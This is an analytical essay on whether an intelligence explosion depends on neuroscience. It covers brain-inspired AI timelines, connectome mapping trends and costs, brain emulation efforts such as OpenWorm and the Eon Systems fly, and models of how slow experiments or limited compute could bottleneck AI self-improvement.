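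Byrnes estimates that researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of work, over no more than about two years, to get from the first clearly promising system to superintelligence. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult 100,000 neuroscience papers. He expects training to need a thousand times less computing than language models used in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is what a brain running at 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would do in thirty years. That speed is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

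Most of this rise would not depend on AI doing AI research. Byrnes expects self-improvement to shorten the last part of the process, after the system has become very capable. If he is right, people might wait a long time for the missing idea and then have very little warning. So even if AI lacks an important principle of the brain, that is not a reason to expect slow progress once somebody finds it.

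### How sudden the change would be

The commenter who replied in the most detail accepts that a new kind of AI might replace language models but doubts that it would arrive so suddenly. Researchers would probably build weak versions first, combine them with language models, and run them on the largest computers available before learning to make them efficient. The commenter expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

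This seems more plausible than Byrnes's account, because a simple idea can take a long time to work well. The commenter notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet developers needed many years to turn that core into today's systems. AlphaZero may also support Byrnes's account less than he suggests. The commenter estimates that a system of its kind needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from the level of a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one. Byrnes replies that a gradual rise requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. The commenter replies that making the algorithm efficient is such an obstacle.

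Other readers question whether the discovery is close. One reader in the same discussion points out that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. If language models stall, this reader sees no reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Another reader answers that experiments have become much cheaper. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Many more people will be able to test their ideas at that scale, but the reader adds that this alone shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

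Another possibility is that AI already uses the cortex's main method. One commenter observes that several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale and not from some undiscovered design. Another, who has modelled the basal ganglia (structures below the cortex that help select actions), suspects that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing. If so, engineers may only need to add parts to a language model, not replace it. Byrnes would reply that no existing program learns as the cortex does, but neuroscientists don't understand the cortex well enough to settle the question.

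Byrnes doubts that language models will find the missing algorithm themselves. He expects them to remain research tools comparable to software libraries and search engines. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that they are already more than that, though people still make the most important contributions. If models take over enough of the search, AI that lacks one of the brain's abilities could help engineers find their own version of that ability before neuroscientists explain the brain's version.

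## How fast brains are being mapped, understood and emulated

If Byrnes is right that engineers need only the cortex's main learning method, they can ignore most of biology. Of the routes to an AI that can do research, only whole brain emulation requires detailed knowledge of biology, because people can't copy a brain until they know how its cells connect and how each kind of cell behaves.

Chalmers uses emulation to support his premise that AI will exist before long. The argument has three steps:

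1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He supports the first step by noting that every organ of the body seems to consist of parts that interact according to laws. For the second, he argues that a computer can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that people keep getting better at simulating living things. The third is true almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation would behave roughly like the original person.

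Some critics reject the argument because they think no computer program can do what a brain does. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that people could then build a machine that uses the same processes. AI would still be possible in that case, but it would depend even more on brain science, because someone would first have to find out what those processes are.

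The timing depends on the second step. The physics suggests that emulation is possible, but it can't be used to predict when it will happen, and Chalmers's "before long" could mean centuries.

### From one emulation to an explosion

An emulated scientist is no more intelligent than the original, but in 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist, and Carl Shulman each described how emulations could transform research.

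Hanson expected dozens of groups to try emulating a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first working emulation would probably be very expensive to run. Its makers would try to make it cheaper by leaving out details while checking that the emulated person stayed sane. He expected the cost to fall quickly by several factors of ten, then much more slowly. Once an emulation cost less than a skilled worker's wage, companies would make huge numbers of copies, and the economy would settle into faster growth.

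Shulman expected a more abrupt change, because emulated engineers could do the research that makes emulations cheaper. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years spent on the design so far, *h* the amount of computing hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then *s* grows at the rate

*ds/dt = h × e(s)*

Suppose a project has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and can run 1,000 emulated researchers, and that *e* doubles whenever *s* doubles. The accumulated research then doubles every 6.9 years. If a government gives the project a hundred times as much hardware, the research doubles every 25 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *e* rises more slowly than *s*, and less time if *e* rises faster. Chan and colleagues express the threshold between these two cases as *r* = 1.

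Shulman (2012) mentions in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that emulations could think faster than people and design successors more capable than themselves.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson that early efficiency gains would be easy. He doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked, and thought that anyone who did understand it could also improve the emulated minds. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so engineers could start by leaving some out. If Yudkowsky is right, emulation could produce the first artificial researcher without an algorithm-level understanding of the brain, but the intelligence explosion might still have to wait for that understanding. But the emulated researchers could look for it themselves, and they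 could stop, copy and alter a brain in ways that no neuroscientist can today.

### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both give the right outputs, but a simulation can do so by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the processes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer well but would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that isn't in the diary. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it didn't.

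To build a brain emulation, researchers have to record a living brain to learn how its neurons behave, map its wiring after death, and combine the results in a computer model. The model also needs a body, real or simulated, so that it has something to sense and control.

The electron microscope images used to make a wiring map show the shape of a synapse but little about which chemicals it uses, which receptors receive them, or which ion channels the neuron has. These determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the neuron fires. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation must include. Some experts think modeling each neuron and its connections will be enough, while others think the model may have to include individual molecules.

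Computing looks like less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse neuron with a fairly simple model takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would then need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern AI chip can supply, and one or two terabytes of memory, which is more than one chip has. At the same figures per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and up to 2.6 petabytes of memory. A large data centre could supply that, although human neurons may need more than mouse neurons do. Moving data between chips could slow the emulation down, and a model that included molecular detail would need far more computing power.

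### The brains on the map

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The main results so far are:

| Published | What researchers mapped | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 |
| 2023 | Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 3,016 |
| 2024 | Adult female fruit fly, whole brain | 139,255 |
| 2025 | Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 |
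| 2026 | Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 166,000 |

Mapping the worm took fifteen years. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly study, was a student at the laboratory where the work began. He told International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team bought a "giant computer" to assemble the map and took about two years to realise it wasn't powerful enough. The computer had 64 kilobytes of memory. The researchers printed their images and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. Their map combined tissue from five worms, so it did not describe any one animal.

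The mouse project, MICrONS, mapped about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Researchers recorded the activity of neurons in a piece of cortex while the mouse watched videos, then cut the tissue into 25,000 slices and found 523 million synapses. The work took more than 150 scientists seven years, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*. The article's figure of over 200,000 neurons probably includes other kinds of cell. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

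The male fly map is larger than the female one mostly because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of a single animal. Another team published a map of the fly's whole nervous system in June 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that this map traces how the nervous system interacts with the body, and suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour without central direction.

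The next whole brain to be mapped will probably be that of a young zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than the fly. Researchers have already imaged it and traced it by computer, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the proofread map within a year or two. It would be the first complete map of a vertebrate's brain. In humans, researchers have mapped about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. That piece contains some 16,000 neurons, and by 2025 researchers had fully proofread 104 of them.

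### Slicing, imaging, tracing and proofreading

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals and slice it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people then check the result.

AI does most of the tracing. To map the male fly, Google's software used a generative model to hide the seams where the tissue was cut, because a gap can make one neuron look like two. Another model then traced each neuron by filling in the space inside its membrane.

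Proofreading has been the slowest and most expensive step. The software sometimes splits a neuron in two or joins two neurons, and one such mistake can misplace thousands of synapses. Mammalian neurons are especially hard to proofread because they are large and have long, complicated branches.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the trust expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million and take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, making up over 95% of the total.

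Better AI has since changed this estimate a lot. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods reduce the most important errors by a factor of ten or more, which lowers the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging for cubic-millimetre volumes of mammalian brain. If that also held for a whole mouse brain, which nobody has shown, the map would cost about $400 million to $600 million. Projects under way in 2025 aimed to map ten cubic millimetres, 2% to 3% of a mouse brain.

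Expansion microscopy, another method in development, might make the work even cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which makes the synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can also label particular molecules to get some of the information that electron microscopes miss. If they gave each neuron its own molecular barcode, software could match up the pieces of a broken neuron without human help.

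A human brain is harder to map mainly because it is larger. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of it would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with one exabyte for a mouse brain, so there is 2,000 to 2,800 times as much tissue to image. At Wellcome's price for the mouse, imaging alone would cost $400 billion to $840 billion and take at least 200,000 microscope-years.

### What the trend predicts

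The largest complete brain map grew from 302 neurons in 1986, for a worm, to 139,255 in 2024, for an adult fly, an average of one doubling every 4.3 years. A mouse brain is nine doublings larger than the fly's, and a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, is about nineteen doublings larger than the fly's. If the trend continued, researchers would finish mapping the mouse brain in about 2063 and the human brain in about 2107.

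These dates depend almost entirely on the choice of starting point. Starting from a 2020 map of about 25,000 neurons in part of an adult fly's brain brings the projected date of the human map forward by half a century. Starting from the fly larva gives an even earlier date, and measuring only from the female fly to the male gives a much later one.

| Maps used | Time per doubling | Mouse brain | Human brain |
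|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) to adult fly (2024) | 4.3 years | 2063 | 2107 |
| Part of a fly brain (2020) to adult fly (2024) | 1.6 years | 2038 | 2055 |
| Fly larva (March 2023) to adult fly (October 2024) | 3.4 months | 2027 | 2030 |
| Female fly (2024) to male fly with nerve cord (2026) | 7.9 years | 2095 | 2176 |

The third row is absurd, since nobody is going to finish a mouse brain next year. The larva and the adult were separate projects that happened to finish close together, so the interval between them doesn't measure how quickly the technology improved. The last row is no better, because the male fly team wasn't trying to map a larger animal. Researchers choose species for scientific reasons, and there aren't many useful ones between a fly and a mouse, so the true record is likely to stay flat for years and then jump.

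The cost per neuron is a better guide, because it falls even while researchers are mapping animals of the same size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, adjusted for inflation, it fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish, halving about every five years. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron would have to fall another 860-fold to bring the total down to $10 billion, about the price of the largest scientific projects. At the same rate, that would take until the late 2070s. But most of the recent fall came from AI, so the cost may now fall much faster than its average rate since 1986. On the other hand, human neurons could be more expensive to trace than those of a young fish.

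The amount of effort could also change the date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A single government could expand a field that small tenfold, so we can't infer much from these projections about how quickly people could map a brain if they thought it was urgent.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system since 1986, but they still can't emulate the worm on a computer. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from ion channels to behaviour. Its simulated worm can crawl but, unlike a real worm, can't find food by smell or learn.

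The most advanced worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and connects them to a simulated body, whose movements change what the worm senses. It reproduces the zigzag path of a worm heading towards food. The team checked its neuron models against recordings for only five neurons and worked out the rest by grouping similar neurons.

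In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and measured the effect for 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the paths expected from the wiring diagram. One reason is that the diagram leaves out chemicals that drift from a neuron to cells it has no synapse with. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes the neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

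The four decades since the worm's brain was mapped aren't a fair measure of how long it takes to get from a map to an emulation. For about half that time, researchers couldn't use light to switch on chosen neurons. They still haven't recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once, and recordings usually cover about half. Models trained on such recordings can predict the worm's activity for about 20 time steps. Simeon and colleagues, who trained models on 284 worms, found that reaching 180 steps would take about thirty times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. Collecting that data would be a lot of work, but researchers know how to do it.

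The shortage of recordings may be permanent for mammals. Researchers can take as long as they like to image a dead brain, but they have to record a living one without damaging it, and physics limits how many neurons they can record at once. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or around 1% of the brain. Emulating a human brain will therefore require working out what most neurons do from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

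### What fly models can predict from wiring

Results from the fly suggest that a brain's structure can predict a surprising amount about how it works. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from its connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total gets high enough. The number of synapses between two neurons sets how strongly one affects the other, and software estimates from the microscope images whether the connection excites or inhibits. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly.

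Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeats a claim that this model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. If correct, that figure can only apply to the behaviours the researchers tested, such as feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes. A hungry fly responds to sugar differently from one that has just eaten, but the model doesn't include hunger.

Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They knew the wiring but not the properties of the individual cells, so they inferred the missing values by training the network to detect motion in videos. The resulting activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is a promising way around the lack of recordings, but it works only if researchers already know what a circuit is for, and they know that for very little of the human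 cortex.

### Testing neuroscience on a microchip

Even perfect data might not be enough to understand a brain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by using neuroscientists' methods to analyse the chip from an early Atari games console, which has about 3,500 transistors. Engineers designed the chip and know exactly how it works, so anyone can check whether the methods give the right answer.

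The researchers had the chip's complete wiring and could record every transistor at every moment, far more than anyone has for a worm. In one test, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games. Just under half of the transistors made no difference when disabled, and almost as many stopped all three games. A few stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors carry out simple operations that only that game happened to need at the time, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. The other methods also found patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

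The study is good evidence that a complete map with complete recordings doesn't automatically lead to algorithm-level understanding. The methods might work better on a brain than on a chip, because nearby neurons often do related things, brains tolerate damage, and evolution had to build them by small changes.

Jonas and Kording's study is also evidence for emulation, although people rarely cite it that way. They experimented on a software copy of the chip, which hobbyists had made by photographing the chip's surface and working out the connections between its transistors. The copy was accurate enough to run the games. Running it required knowing how a transistor behaves, but not what the circuits were for. Neuroscientists don't yet know that much about how neurons behave, and neurons come in far more varieties than transistors. A 2023 catalogue of the human brain, based on which genes are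 active in each cell, lists more than 3,000 types of cell.

### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project tried to simulate a brain before the necessary data existed. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the bid, had said in 2009 that people could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million.

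In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management. The project changed its leadership the next year and shifted to brain atlases, shared databases and computing tools. It produced many of these but no working simulation of a human brain. Markram's separate Swiss project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2015. His team had no connectome for that tissue, so they estimated the connections from statistics about the shapes and positions of cells.

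The outcome refutes Markram's timetable, but it is weaker evidence about emulation in general, because when the project began, the worm was the only animal with a complete wiring diagram and AI tracing was at an early stage. It is still a reason to be wary of forecasts that count only computing power. The project had access to some of Europe's largest supercomputers, but its modellers didn't have the data to make good use of them.

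### The emulated fly of March 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed that a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain was controlling a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In the company's video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

A few days later Eon Systems published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), in which the team explains that it joined existing models. The brain is Shiu's model, and Shiu worked on the project. The body is a published virtual fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain, and from a few of the brain's output neurons back to the body.

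A separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs, and the brain model's output neurons only signal when to turn, speed up or groom. The company compares this to steering a car without simulating its engine. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the program uses only a few of them. The team set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The simulated fly's visual system is connected, but the company calls it "somewhat 'decorative'" because it barely affects what the fly does. The model has almost no learning, hormones or internal states.

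This doesn't meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which includes neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical systems that adjust the brain's activity. Shiu is one of the five people who wrote that standard. Eon Systems calls the fly a research and demonstration platform and says it isn't proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

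The fly model still shows some progress. In 2010 nobody could have connected a model of an adult insect's whole brain to a body and produced recognisable feeding and grooming. But most of that progress came from the connectome, and the walking, which is the behaviour most like a living fly's, came from ordinary machine learning.

### Does emulation need understanding first?

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who has promoted emulation for many years, thinks people can emulate a brain by understanding only its parts, without explaining how the whole brain thinks. They would divide it into pieces small enough to study, measure how each piece turns inputs into outputs, and put the measured pieces together. The copied games chip shows that this can work.

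Byrnes disagrees. In a 2023 post, he gives eight examples to explain his pessimism about uploading a brain without reverse-engineering it. He argues that neurons do so many strange things that people who copy them blindly are likely to miss something important, and would then have trouble finding out why the emulation didn't work. Someone who knew what a circuit was for could tell which details mattered and ignore the rest. He also expects that anyone with this knowledge could use it to build brain-inspired AI, and would finish that well before a working emulation.

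The research so far gives Byrnes some support. Zanichelli and colleagues write that recordings alone often can't determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity, as happens in the lobster's stomach circuit. The model can then match the whole recording and still behave wrongly in a new situation. Researchers have made good progress without recordings on the fly's motion detectors, but they relied on knowing the circuit's purpose.

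Koene's method hasn't had a proper test, though Haspel and colleagues proposed one in 2023. They want to stimulate every neuron in the worm, alone and in combination, measure how each one responds to its inputs, and build a simulation from the measurements. They expect the experiments to take thousands of hours. If the simulated worm behaved like a real one, even in situations the experiments hadn't covered, that would show that people can emulate a small nervous system without first explaining it. If the simulation failed even with such complete data, copying a human brain without understanding it would look hopeless.

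The disagreement between Byrnes and Koene matters less for the intelligence explosion than it seems to. If Byrnes is right, people will understand the brain's algorithms before they can emulate it, and emulation will never be the fastest route to AI. If Koene is right, emulation depends mainly on mapping and measurement, and on the more plausible trends a map of the human brain is still decades away. Either way, as lessdazed pointed out in 2011, emulation only sets a latest date for AI.

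### Kurzweil's date for the brain

In 2010 Kurzweil predicted that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain within two decades, by about 2030. The plan he described to Allen a year later depended on knowing how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect.

Scientists are a long way from understanding the human brain or mapping all of it. They have catalogued thousands of types of human brain cell, but they can't predict how most of them behave in a working circuit. They have mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain at the level of synapses, and the mapped volume would have to double about twenty times to cover the whole brain. Kurzweil often argues that exponential progress looks slow until just before the end, since a project that is 1% complete needs only seven more doublings, but the human map is far less than 1% complete. To finish it by the end of 2030, researchers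 would have to double the amount they have mapped every two and a half months, starting now.

He could still be right without a complete map, because his real aim was to understand the brain's principles of operation. In 2028, someone might discover how the cortex learns from data that already exists. But neuroscientists' conflicting theories about this show little sign of converging. The forecast will probably fail, and by a wide margin if it means understanding the whole brain.

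Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by about 2030 looks much better than his forecast for brain science. In 2005 he expected brain science to supply many of AI's methods, but AI has advanced while the human brain has remained almost entirely unmapped. This is awkward for his account of how AI would develop, but it is worse for Allen and Greaves. They were largely right about how slowly people would come to understand the brain, and wrongly expected AI to be equally slow as a result.

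## Whether slow laboratory experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion

People have automated part of AI research even though brain science is slow, but biology could still matter later. Biological experiments take as long as cells take to divide or patients take to recover. An AI that had a thousand good ideas a day would still have to wait for the results. Whether that wait would hold back an intelligence explosion depends on which experiments AI research needs.

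### One turn of the loop

To test an idea, such as a better way to choose training data, an AI researcher writes the code, trains one model with the change and one without it, tests both, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. An AI that took over the researcher's job would go through the same steps, all on a computer, so it would not have to wait for anything to grow, heal or reproduce. The slowest step is usually the training run, whose length depends on the size of the model and on the number and speed of the chips.

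*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models the self-improvement loop with three inputs: human labour, the abilities of existing AI, and computing power for training. It considers whether a continuing need for people, too little computing power, or too little data could break the loop, but not whether a shortage of laboratory results could.

Laboratory work would become part of the cycle of AI self-improvement if AI progress came to depend on new findings about the brain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the symbol *τ* for the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research ability. If every improvement needed a two-year study of mice, *τ* would be at least two years, and ten rounds of improvement would take at least twenty years, however fast the AI worked in between. This estimate assumes that each new generation of AI needs its own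 discovery about the brain, which is an even stronger claim than the biological requirement and one that AI's record so far gives no reason to believe.

### How much intelligence can speed up experiments

Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, has put the general argument about experiments into a formula. In the model that Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test next from a pool in which a fraction *r* would pay off. With probability *β* it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. A more intelligent agent has a higher *β*, but each test takes everyone the same time. The more intelligent agent therefore reaches its next success faster by a factor of

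*M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]*

where *β₁* belongs to the more intelligent agent and *β₂* to the other. Suppose one agent always chooses perfectly, so that *β₁* is 1, while the other has a *β₂* of 0.1. If 5% of the hypotheses would pay off, the second agent succeeds in 14.5% of its tests, and the perfect agent is 6.9 times faster. If half of them would pay off, the advantage shrinks to 1.8 times, because guessing works well too. As good hypotheses get rarer, the advantage approaches *β₁/β₂*, which is 10 here, but never exceeds it.

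That ceiling is less restrictive than it sounds. If the weaker agent chose well only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling would be 1,000. Luuk's stronger point is that even an agent that never picks a bad hypothesis has to wait for its tests to finish. If a goal requires *n* successful tests, one after another, reaching it takes at least *n* times the length of a test. Twenty successive tests of six months each would take ten years.

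A simple rule follows for any project. Let *s* be the share of its present duration that nothing can shorten. If everything else goes *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

*1 / [s + (1 − s)/k]*

which can't exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and six of those are unavoidable trials, *s* is 0.5, so even an AI that did everything else instantly would only halve the time. If *s* is 0.1, the limit is a tenfold speed-up.

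Luuk's strongest assumption, as he acknowledges, is that intelligence can't shorten a test. An AI might invent an instrument that directly shows what people now infer from months of experiments. He answers that someone would have to test the instrument too, but accepts that later experiments could then go much faster. Running experiments in parallel helps a lot when they don't depend on each other, but it doesn't remove the limit, because a laboratory that starts a thousand five-year studies today will still have no results for five years.

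Luuk's model also keeps each agent's *β* fixed. A successful test can open up new hypotheses, which Luuk regards as a small-scale version of self-improvement, but the agent never gets better at choosing between them, as it would in an intelligence explosion. Choosing better wouldn't lower the minimum time, so this omission matters less than the length of the tests.

Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where an agent can test ideas quickly enough to search through a huge number of bad ones. AI research is mostly digital. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligent machine could produce a new medicine or material overnight, but a weak reason to doubt that AI could quickly improve AI.

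### Computing power is the bottleneck inside the loop

AI research does have slow and expensive experiments in the form of training runs. If AI systems take over the thinking but get no additional chips to test their ideas on, progress could stall. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

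The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power count equally, and AI provides a hundred times as many researchers while computing power stays the same. If *σ* is 2, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If *σ* is 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and even infinitely many researchers would only double it.

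Whitfill and Wu show that when *σ* is above 1, better software alone can set off an explosion, as long as the difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't rise too fast. When *σ* is below 1, it can do so only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. In that case progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

To estimate *σ*, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all, with one per company per year. Their basic equation is

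*ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p)*

where *K* is the computing power a company uses for research, *H* is its number of staff, *w* is the average wage and *p* is the price of computing. Computing got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power can replace each other easily.

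They then tried a second version, in which the important input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, rather than raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are no use without more large experiments.

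The two estimates disagree because they assume different things about what researchers can learn from small experiments. If a trick that helps a small model usually helps a large one, raw computing power is the right measure, and clever researchers can get more out of it. If many tricks work only at full size, the number of large experiments matters more. An AI that was better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones would need fewer large experiments.

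We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too. They say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

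Even the pessimistic estimate doesn't support the claim that an explosion has to wait for biology, because people relieve a shortage of computing power by building chips, data centres and power stations. Whitfill and Wu hold computing power fixed to isolate the effect of software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers a wider loop, in which the economic output from better AI pays for more computing power. That loop would be slower than a software-only loop because factories take years to build, but it doesn't depend on biology experiments either.

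### How fast the rest of biology advances

Medicine offers the clearest evidence that biology is getting more expensive to advance. OpenAI reports that the cost of developing a drug roughly doubles every nine years, which would raise it almost fiftyfold in half a century. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. According to liangchang's *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, a drug entering clinical trials had about a 10% chance of approval in 2014 and has had closer to an 8% chance more recently.

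As with the complexity brake, though, a growing research effort can make up for the rising difficulty. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring. If AI provided a huge number of new researchers, biology might benefit in the same way, except where experiments have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond.

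Waiting for experimental results can take years. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics, gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Final-stage trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone. Teslo points out that these trials succeed 84% of the time, against 58% for all diseases, because tests in rats predict unusually well how people will respond. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Better predictions raised the success rate without making trials faster or cheap enough to attract investors.

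Protein structure is the best evidence that AI can get around slow laboratory experiments. In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions of the shape of every protein in the human body. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, people had needed about fifty years to work out half of those shapes by hand. The article attributes AlphaFold's success to a large, clean database of known structures, a well-defined answer, and existing methods for checking the predictions. Cancer research has none of these advantages to the same degree. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, and the cure for one might be a small molecule or a living cell. No drug that its makers describe as AI-discovered had reached the market when the article appeared.

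Some laboratories have started to let AI run experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes Berkeley's A-Lab, where an AI agent interprets the results from laboratory robots and proposes the next round of experiments. But the A-Lab makes materials, which don't have to be kept alive. In biology, Briefly's *Daily briefing* reports small trials of robot "scientists" that can move liquids between containers but struggle with tasks that need dexterity. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, explains that automation works best for tests repeated on an enormous scale, whereas much of biology consists of delicate procedures that each laboratory does only occasionally. In a survey cited by R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, 13% of life-science professionals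 saw value from AI in automating experiments and workflows, against 54% for preparing reports and submissions to regulators.

### Amodei's estimate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who used to work in biology, expects AI to speed the field up about tenfold. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that this AI would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Besides analysing data, it would plan experiments, invent new methods, and direct people or robots to carry out the work.

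His main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress. Most are tools, such as CRISPR for editing genes. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, so skill seems to matter more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could work on them at once.

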